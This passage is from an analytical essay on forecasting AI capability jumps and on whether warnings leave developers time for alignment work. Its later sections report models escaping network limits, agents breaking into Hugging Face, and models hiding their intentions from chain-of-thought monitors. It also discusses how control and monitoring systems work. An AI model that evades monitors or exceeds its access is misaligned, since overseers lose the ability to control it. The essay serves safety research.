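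In another experiment, they predicted a chained task's whole learning curve from the curves of other tasks, assuming that tasks with similar internal representations would follow similar curves. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model, with an average error of 7 to 20 percentage points. This shows a link between what happens inside a model and when it learns a task, but it was not a forecast. The researchers derived each task's representation only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the model already had to be able to do the task. They also predicted each point on the curve from other tasks' scores at the same stage of training.

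### Tests that don't follow the curves

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict even when the model steadily assigns more probability to the right answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this difficulty to the incorrect answer options.

Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 1%, the most likely wrong option 0.5%, and the rest to words that aren't options. A larger model gives the right option 2% and the wrong one 3%. The probability of the right option has doubled, so the loss on it has fallen, but the larger model now chooses the wrong answer. To predict the score, a forecaster must also know how the probabilities of particular wrong options will change.

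All three researchers who argued in 2023 that emergence was a mirage also worked on this paper. The two papers are compatible, but the later one shows why the earlier one doesn't solve the forecasting problem. The researchers suggest that the probabilities of wrong options may follow their own scaling laws, which a forecaster could fit.

Smooth curves may be the exception even on tests with a clear definition of success. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed 46 tests from an earlier project that had related models' loss to their test scores. Only 18 (39%) closely followed a simple curve. On the other 28, performance fell with scale, went up and down, varied too much to show a pattern, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

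Lourie and colleagues also found that the text used to measure loss could change which training data looked better. Models trained on one collection of web text improved sooner on CoQA, a question-answering test, than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but the other collection seemed better when they measured it on computer code. Forecasters who use loss to measure progress therefore have to choose which text to measure it on, and there is no obvious right choice.

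A trend can also disappear when another team runs the same test. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell as scale increased in one project but followed a clean curve in another. The projects differed in details such as the models' design and the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one project's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal the trend.

The BoolQ case suggests that some of the 28 irregular tests might look regular with a wider range of models. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better curve-fitting methods could help. Still, given the 39% figure, it is unsafe to assume that a new test will follow a curve just because a few well-known ones do.

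Loss is a more reliable guide to ability when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes research in which models with the same pretraining loss had similar abilities despite differences in size, design and training settings, as long as they had learned from the same data. Snell and colleagues found that two generations of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training data reached the MMLU threshold at different losses, even when loss was measured on the same text. Their method correctly predicted which generation would reach the threshold first, but it needed a separate set of finetuning runs for each. Developers who improve their data between models would likewise need new finetuning runs to update their forecasts.

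### When training continues after pretraining

Nearly all of these forecasts assume that pretraining determines what a model can do. That was a reasonable assumption for GPT-4. OpenAI reports that the model did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The abilities of later reasoning models depend more on what happens after pretraining. Berti and colleagues describe these systems as language models that are also trained with reinforcement learning and that search through possible solutions while working on a problem. Two such models could have the same pretraining loss but very different abilities, and a curve based on that loss would give the same forecast for both.

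Ruan and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem because it starts from measured test results, which already include the effects of later training. They found similar patterns among models trained to follow instructions, and they could also predict the gains that stronger models would get from techniques such as writing out intermediate steps. But when they relate compute to capabilities, they count only pretraining compute. To include reinforcement learning compute, developers would need to do several reinforcement learning runs of different lengths from the same pretrained model and check whether the results follow a curve at all.

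In Snell and colleagues' experiments, finetuned checkpoints could do tasks that prompted models would manage only after several times as much pretraining. A forecast of when prompted models will gain an ability can therefore come too late if developers, or anyone else with access to the weights, train a weaker model directly for that ability.

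## Were the large capability jumps of recent years foreseen?

Forecasters missed most of the large jumps, although by late 2025 they could predict the average pace of progress fairly well. They worked almost entirely from the test scores of finished models. Their forecasts tended to fail when developers changed how they trained or ran their models, because older scores contained little information about the effects of such a change.

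### GPT-3, MATH and the expert panels

GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples is a mixed case. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* treats it as a discovery made after training, but the paper that introduced GPT-3 presents the training run as a test of the hypothesis that this ability would improve strongly with scale. OpenAI's researchers thought this plausible because GPT-2 had already learned some tasks from its prompt, though badly, and the loss had kept falling as models grew. They published the hypothesis together with the result, so there is no earlier published forecast to check.

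MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, is a better test because forecasters predicted AI scores on it in advance. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned predictions from experienced forecasters. The best model at the time solved about 7% of the problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 52% by 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50% in June 2022, close to what they had expected for 2025.

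The early evidence on mathematical reasoning was misleading. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" compared models of different sizes and concluded that strong mathematical reasoning could not practically be reached by making models larger. That was a fair reading of the trend across model sizes, but Google combined scale with other methods. It trained Minerva further on scientific and mathematical text, had it write out its steps, and took the most common of many answers.

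Panels of experts have also expected slower progress than occurred. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI experts gave an AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave it a 2.3% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Events with an 8.6% chance sometimes happen, so this one result doesn't prove the experts wrong, but progress was faster than they expected, as it was on MATH.

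### When did anyone notice that progress had sped up?

OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Researchers therefore need a scale that outlasts any single benchmark to tell whether these models changed the pace of progress.

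Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score depends on its capability $C$, the benchmark's difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$ that is specific to the benchmark:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

A model scores 50% on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Fitting all the scores together places every model on one scale, even if two models never took the same test. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units, putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

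Ho and colleagues found that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed in April 2024. Their paper appeared 20 months later, in December 2025, and seems to be Epoch's first report of the change. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had published an earlier hint. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 its researchers reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They added that the pace might have quickened in 2024, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts. Even this tentative report came almost a year after Epoch's date for the change.

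Ho and colleagues also designed an alarm for such accelerations. It fits two straight lines to the leading models' capabilities and sounds if the second is at least twice as steep as the first. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. It also sounded in 38% of simulations without acceleration, a rate that ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. On the real data, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, so the alarm would not have sounded. A slightly lower threshold would have detected this acceleration but caused even more false alarms.

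With today's index, observers could have noticed in December 2024 that OpenAI's o1 scored higher than expected. On Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, a new leading model of the older kind should have scored between about 127 and 138 points in September 2024, when o1-mini came out and scored 136.6. By December the top of the range had risen to about 139, and the full o1 model scored 142.7. But Epoch built the index only in 2025, and these ranges draw on models released as late as February 2025. A forecaster who had extended the trend from September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's scores, though only slightly according to Ho and colleagues.

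### A doubtful date and a disputed cause

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth rose from about 8 to 15 points a year on 8 April 2024, but the 90% interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The whole interval precedes the release of o1-preview, which makes it harder to attribute the speedup to reasoning models. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same difficulty for METR's data, in which the faster trend seems to start in February or March 2024 and includes several models that don't reason at length.

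Epoch's fitting method may explain part of the mismatch. It joined the two lines end to end, so the curve could bend but not jump. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch fitted reasoning models separately and found growth of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other. A joined curve can fit such a jump only by bending early. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the other in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model was available. The early date is therefore consistent with reasoning models being the cause, but doesn't confirm that they were.

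In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch tested several explanations of the curve's shape by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and comparing how well each predicted later data. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of four measures, but several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. The other three measures draw mostly on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

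Some forecasters predicted a slowdown instead. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fitted S-shaped curves to METR's time horizons, one for the abilities of base models and one for reasoning. It put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and predicted that the one for reasoning would come in "the near future", followed by a plateau. The best score on Epoch's index then rose from 156.2 in February to 162.5 in June, somewhat faster than its trend. This is evidence against the forecast but doesn't refute it, because the paper modelled a different measure and gave no specific date for the second inflection point.

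### Cyber ability in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, was already tracking models' cyber ability when that ability jumped in 2026. AISI gives models self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It uses these estimates to calculate the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time.

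In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since substantially exceeded both trends.

A rough calculation shows the size of the surprise. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could do 16-minute tasks at this level of reliability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 just under seven months later. Starting from 16 minutes, the slower trend would have given about 29 minutes by then and the faster one about 43. Mythos Preview instead completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each of which would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. (Sonnet 4.5 may not lie exactly on AISI's fitted curves, so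 the two forecasts are only approximate.)

AISI had not predicted the jump, and it describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The change from 8 months to 4.7 was a warning that the trend was unstable. It gave reason to expect further acceleration, but not enough information to predict its size or date. Leaving out any one model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but this check only tests how much the trend depends on any single past model. It could not show that the next models would depart from the trend.

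Capabilities also improved without a new product, between checkpoints of the same model. AISI runs cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks without active defences. A model starts with access to one part of the network and must carry out a long attack. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI's tests of the earlier checkpoint would have understated what the model could do after further training.

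Signs of the new ability soon appeared outside the tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the release of Mythos Preview. Some of the rise may be due to people searching harder, and the figures are for reported vulnerabilities, not attacks.

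### When models outgrow the test

METR's time horizons have become hard to measure because the best models now succeed at nearly all the available tasks. An evaluator finds the horizon by seeing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model passes the longest tasks as easily as the rest, the evaluator can't tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

The uncertainty was already large in late 2025. In data reproduced by Epoch AI, METR estimated a time horizon of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. That range covers more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. By April 2026, METR's estimates had reached roughly 17 hours, according to an online explainer by Globaia, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

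AISI has the same problem with cyber tasks, the longest of which takes 12 hours. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task because without this limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon. The limit also makes models comparable over time, but it understates what they can do. In its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that performance would improve with still more. Longer tasks would help, but evaluators also need skilled people to attempt them, and AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks.

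A trend in time horizons is least informative when a model far exceeds its predecessors, because evaluators can see that the model has left the trend but can't tell by how much. METR's trend is also better evidence about programming than about other work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that the trend mainly covers software and research engineering, though METR found broadly similar rates of improvement across nine groups of benchmarks.

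### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that models must learn to play without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. At the launch in March 2026, the best of the leading AI systems, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

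By then, ARC Prize's July score of 30% for Claude Opus 5 had already provided partial evidence of the jump. The March scores had provided no comparable evidence.

ARC Prize also predicted before the launch that even an AI able to solve the games would need more moves than a person, because it would have to explore more. It acknowledges in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that this was wrong for frontier models. Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Such models generally play about as efficiently as people once they work out a game's rules.

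Those efficiency results come from a different harness (the software that connects a model to the games). The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. With it, Astra scored 99.9%. At low reasoning effort, the difference was even larger, with 17.5% on the standard harness and 98.0% on the other. A forecaster who knew everything about the model could still have been wrong by 80 points without knowing which harness ARC Prize would use.

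### How a leap can lie on a smooth trend

Astra scored 167 on Epoch's index, close to the 165.3 points that Epoch's trend predicted for a new leading model on that release day. The prediction's 90% range was 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch had fitted the trend to data it accessed on 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release.

An older forecast also held up. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extrapolated a rise of 0.55 units a year on their original scale (95% range 0.45 to 0.67). One of their units equals roughly 24 index points, judging by the models that set the index's scale. Added to GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025, that rise gives about 164 points in September 2026, with a range of about 161 to 167. Astra scored near the top of that range.

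The formula behind the index has the same S-shape as Ruan and colleagues' law, so steady growth can again produce a leap on a single test. Imagine a test on which a model with 155 index points scores 0.5% and a model with 167 scores 63%, much like Claude Opus 4.6 and Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The S-shaped curve through those two points gives:

| Index | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| 155 | 0.5% |
| 158 | 2% |
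| 161 | 8% |
| 164 | 28% |
| 167 | 63% |
| 170 | 88% |

On the curve, each three-point increase in the index multiplies the odds of success by about 4.3. The actual scores were less regular. Claude Opus 5 had about 161.6 index points in July and scored 30%, while the curve gives 11% for that index value.

Averaging also smooths the index, as it does a language model's loss. The index combines about 40 benchmarks, so a leap on one has little effect on the total if the others move as usual. Some benchmarks also depart consistently from the index. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming test, and worse on one that uses images, than their overall capability predicted.

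This explanation works better after a leap than before it. In March, all the ARC-AGI-3 scores lay on the flat lower end of the curve, so they gave little indication of how steep it was. If the curve had been half as steep, the same rise in the index would have taken the score from 0.5% to only 8%. Ho and colleagues note that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks for this reason. A forecaster who relied on it would tend to expect AI systems to take longer to do well on such benchmarks than they actually do.

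The smoothness also depends partly on the choice of scale. *General capability*, a critical essay, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130. Ho and colleagues did not assume steady growth over time in their method, so the straight line is a real finding about benchmark scores, but equal steps on the index need not bring equal changes in what models can do in the world. ARC Prize looked at how Astra played its games and called the model "a noticeable step-function change".

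Another broad index shows how much the choice of tests matters. When OpenAI launched Astra, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a result quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. Within a week, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the same two models on a revised version of its index, where Astra was 6 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and tied for first place.

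People who disagree about whether a jump was predictable may therefore be talking about different things. Epoch's trend predicted roughly how capable the next leading model would be overall, but not that it would learn unfamiliar games more efficiently than people. A developer worried about a particular dangerous ability needs a forecast of that ability.

### Signals from inside frontier models

None of these forecasts used the local learning coefficient, a known circuit or a progress measure. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 did cover a particular ability, but it too relied on the test scores of smaller models.

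Anthropic monitors acceleration with its own version of Epoch's index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to the company. Anthropic fits two connected lines to the scores over time and compares their slopes, much as Ho and colleagues did. The internal benchmarks may help because they can include difficult tests that public indexes lack. But the comparison detects a change in pace only after it has affected the scores, and a steeper second line doesn't show which ability is about to appear.

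## Would the warning come early enough for alignment work?

A warning during a training run would probably give a developer enough time to stop the run, but not enough to develop a new way of aligning the model. Developing one might require pausing the run for months. Forecasts from smaller models could give several months' notice, though only of abilities that somebody has thought to test for.

### From training steps to days

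Researchers have measured most lead times in training steps, in networks far smaller than a frontier model. The table converts the warning from each signal into days for a hypothetical frontier run that trains at a constant speed and gains the ability on day 60. It assumes the same proportions as in the original experiment. The figures are only illustrations, because nobody has shown that those proportions hold at frontier scale.

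| Signal | Measured by | When it changed | Warning before day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | Howe | 50 steps before a transition at about step 6,500 | 11 hours |
| Previous-token head | Howe | At 0.84 of the time to the transition | 9 days |
| Fall in the LLC | Hoogland and colleagues | 2,000 steps before step 8,500 | 14 days |
| Commutator defect, slowest SCAN run | Xu | Step 3,000, with grokking at step 115,000 | 58 days |

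The two longest lead times are the hardest to use. Hoogland and colleagues recognised the fall in the LLC only after training, and Xu's alarm came early in fast and slow runs alike, so it didn't indicate when the gain would come. Howe's previous-token alarm would sound on about day 51, with a forecast interval of day 56 to day 69. The developer would have to be ready by day 56, so it could count on less than six days of warning.

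Some of that time goes on measuring and deciding:

$$\text{usable warning}=\text{lead time}-\text{time to measure}-\text{time to confirm and decide}$$

If the developer tests a checkpoint every two days and each test takes a day, up to three days can pass before anyone sees the result, which would leave about two and a half days.

The warning would be much shorter for copying, the ability Howe studied, because large models form induction heads in the first 1–2% of training. If copying appeared 2% of the way through a 60-day run, the alarm would come about four and a half hours earlier.

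### From compute to months

Forecasts based on smaller models have leads in compute. If the compute used for frontier training grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the industry takes this long to increase it by a factor of $k$:

$$\text{months}=12\times\frac{\log k}{\log g}$$

If compute grows fivefold a year, roughly the rate Epoch AI has estimated, the longest lead Snell and colleagues found, 4.3 times in compute, equals about 11 months, and the shortest, 1.9 times, about 5 months. With tenfold growth, they would equal about 8 and 3 months.

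This conversion assumes that compute rises smoothly, but a developer may train its next model with ten times the compute of its last. An ability that appears only at the end of that run is too far away to forecast from the last model. The developer could still forecast it from the new run's checkpoints, once the run was close enough to the transition. In a 60-day run, a lead of 4.3 times would allow a forecast on day 14, leaving 46 days, and a lead of 1.9 times would allow one on day 32, leaving 28. The finetuning experiments would use up some of that time.

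The thousandfold lead in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 equals more than four years of growth at fivefold a year. But developers can train small models at any time, so the notice depends on when they make the forecast. OpenAI made this one before training was complete, but possibly only shortly before.

A lead measured in compute may also give less time than it used to. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than before. A developer could then pass through a transition without the large increase in compute that the conversion from compute to time assumes.

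### How long responses take

A developer with the right equipment can stop a run within seconds of deciding to do so. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In an earlier incident, in September 2026, a research model in training got around the limits on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but about two and a half hours passed before staff shut the run down by hand, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

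Even two and a half hours is short compared with a lead of several days. Going back to an earlier checkpoint should also be quick, since the developer only has to load saved weights. But if training then continues in the same way, the ability will probably appear again.

Repairing safeguards takes days or weeks. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. The company resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

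An earlier pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring to more of its training.

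During these weeks OpenAI also worked on alignment, but mainly by applying existing techniques to more stages of training. For example, it improved the reward models that score a model's behaviour and trained models to be more honest about their actions. That is a much smaller job than inventing a technique. When OpenAI later described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model, it credited several long-running projects, some of which had changed pretraining.

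Methods that change pretraining are especially hard to add after an alarm. In the 60-day example, a developer that gets the warning on day 51 and wants to change the training from day 20 onwards has to discard 31 days of work. If the change has to apply from the start, the developer has to discard all 51 days.

If the developer pauses the training run, the ability gets no closer, so the lead only has to be long enough for the developer to notice the alarm and stop the run. The time available for alignment work then depends on how long the developer is willing to wait. For example, a nine-day lead followed by a six-month pause gives researchers six months.

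Researchers would spend the months of warning with a model that doesn't yet have the ability. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, methods that work on this model could fail after the transition. Researchers could train an isolated copy past the transition and test the methods on it, but then they would already have built the system the alarm was meant to warn them about.

### Setting the alarm early

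Developers can give themselves more time by setting an alert below the level of ability that concerns them. Suppose that the length of task a model can do doubles every $D$ months. If the company tests its models every $T$ months and needs $R$ months to prepare, it should set the alert at

$$\text{alert}=\text{limit}\times 2^{-(T+R)/D}$$

A company that tests monthly, needs three months to prepare, and wants its safeguards ready before a model can do eight-hour cyber tasks would need to set its alert four months ahead of that limit. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can do was doubling every 8 months, which would put the alert at 5.7 hours. Its February 2026 estimate, a doubling every 4.7 months, would put the alert at 4.4 hours. If the company chose 5.7 hours and progress followed the faster estimate, it would have a little over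 two months instead of four. No alert level below the limit helps if a new model passes both the alert level and the limit between two tests.

Google DeepMind's framework takes this approach, with early-warning evaluations and alert thresholds. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. A score above one suggests that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability, and the company's safety advisers can then ask experts to investigate further. OpenAI runs the tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since people may later find better ways to elicit them.

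OpenAI's framework also has two levels of concern, "High" and "Critical". A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well. Reaching High can therefore serve as a warning of Critical. In cybersecurity, OpenAI first treated a released model as High in February 2026 and could no longer rule out Critical for Astra in August, so the warning came about six months ahead.

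OpenAI's framework gives two definitions of Critical for AI systems that improve themselves, a leading indicator and a lagging one. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, with that pace sustained for several months. If "several" means three, about three new generations would already exist by the time OpenAI could confirm the lagging indicator. Neither indicator gives advance warning, because OpenAI can observe even the leading one only once a system has the ability.

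OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes another kind of margin. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule out that possibility, even without direct evidence. This brings the response forward but causes more false alarms.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models also spreads testing over a model's life. *EU's general purpose AI code*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, explains that developers run lighter evaluations at chosen points from early development onwards, then a full assessment before release against risk tiers set in advance. The spacing of the early tests matters as much as their quality. If they are 30 days apart, they can easily miss a warning that appears only nine days before a capability gain.

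### The 27 days before Astra's release

OpenAI had to use its margin in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems.

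OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the announcement to internal evaluations from the previous few days and to expert assessments. The model being tested, Astra, already worked. OpenAI had published its solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems on 1 August, according to Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra*. The warning therefore came 27 days before the release but gave no advance notice of the ability itself, which Astra probably already had.

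OpenAI acted before it was sure. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, moved testing into isolated environments and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new rules, but a significant number of jobs were still waiting. The two-week training pause that OpenAI announced that day was partly a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't involve Astra.

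Meanwhile, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. On 1 September, two days before the release began, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

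Confirmation took 25 of the 27 days. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation before starting on safeguards, it would have had to delay the release or finish the work in two days. Acting on "cannot rule out" gave it nearly four weeks to strengthen and test protections.

By 1 September, Astra was refusing 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, so OpenAI also used automated filters and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. To check for misbehaviour by the model itself, OpenAI set traps modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, without its cyber safeguards in place, so they don't measure how often either model would misbehave in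 ordinary use.

The September incident came less than three weeks after this release. OpenAI had spent much of August improving the isolation of its research systems, yet a model in training still found a gap in the network settings. The incident suggests that a few weeks were not enough to find every weakness, though it doesn't show that Astra was unsafe to release. On 5 November, only nine weeks after Astra's release began, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

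### An alarm without an agreed response

One objection to all such alarms is that they are useless if nobody has decided how to respond. The September incident supports this objection. OpenAI's monitor worked and a person saw the alert, but NDTV quotes OpenAI as saying there was confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. More warning would not have resolved that confusion.

The same problem arose with the Critical level. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. A commentary from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response. When the warning came for Astra sixteen months later, OpenAI still hadn't finished the update. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI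 safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was rewriting the document. The company therefore designed part of its response in the same weeks that it needed to carry out that response.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes that engineers and executives agree on their response before a system crosses a threshold, borrowing a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It defines warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. The levels depend on how often worrying behaviour appears and whether it appears outside the laboratory. But the institute leaves concrete countermeasures to later publications, so for now the scale would help a company judge how serious a situation is without helping it choose a response.

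A default action is simpler. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, its most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even without proof that the danger is real. The September run shows that a default also needs equipment to carry it out, which is the purpose of Control Room. If Control Room fails, it blocks the models' output until it is working again.

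Defaults are harder to justify when most alarms are false, but the response can be matched to the alarm. If an alarm is right with probability $p$, and a response costing $C$ would prevent a loss of $H$, the response is worthwhile on average when

$$C<pH$$

Suppose that missing a dangerous transition would harm a company as much as pausing training for 1,000 days. An alarm that is right only 3% of the time, like the weak grokking detector in a setting where transitions are rare, would still justify a pause of up to 30 days if the pause prevented the harm. If the pause only delayed the harm, the company would need to spend those days on work that could prevent it. Developers could start with small steps, such as saving a checkpoint and running more tests, and pause for longer only if the evidence strengthens.

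Competition may lead developers to weaken even an agreed response. Anthropic once pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but scaled the pledge back in February 2026. According to Mint, it argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful rivals carried on. OpenAI's framework similarly lets it lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. An outsider therefore can't work out from a developer's lead time alone how much alignment work a warning would lead to.

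### Measures that developers train against

The second objection is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. If developers watched for previous-token heads and also penalized them in the training loss, a model might learn to copy by the alternative route that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, and the ability would form without triggering a warning.

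Developers have little reason to do this with signs of ordinary abilities, since they want their models to have those abilities. The objection is more serious for monitors of misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. If training penalises a model whenever this reasoning reveals a bad intention, the model may learn to stop writing the intention down. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a chain of thought doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in this way.

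Tests can lose their value without any deliberate attempt to beat them. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen material from ExploitBench during training, which would make its perfect score less meaningful. It therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which confirmed the earlier result, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

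Developers can protect other measures in the same way by keeping some out of training and replacing them as they become less reliable. They can also combine measures that fail for different reasons. OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that examine a model's internal activity, then passes suspicious cases to systems that check both its actions and its written reasoning. A model that learned to write innocent-looking reasoning would still have to take the forbidden action. The company estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers.

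Developers who keep a measure out of the loss can still optimize against it by discarding runs that set off an alarm and trying again. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of runs that produce a deceptive model and never gives a false alarm. If half of all runs produce a deceptive model, so will about 9% of the runs that pass. If 90% of all runs do, the figure rises to about 47%. Many alarms suggest that the overall rate is high, so a developer should trust a run that passes after many failures much less than one that passes on the first try.
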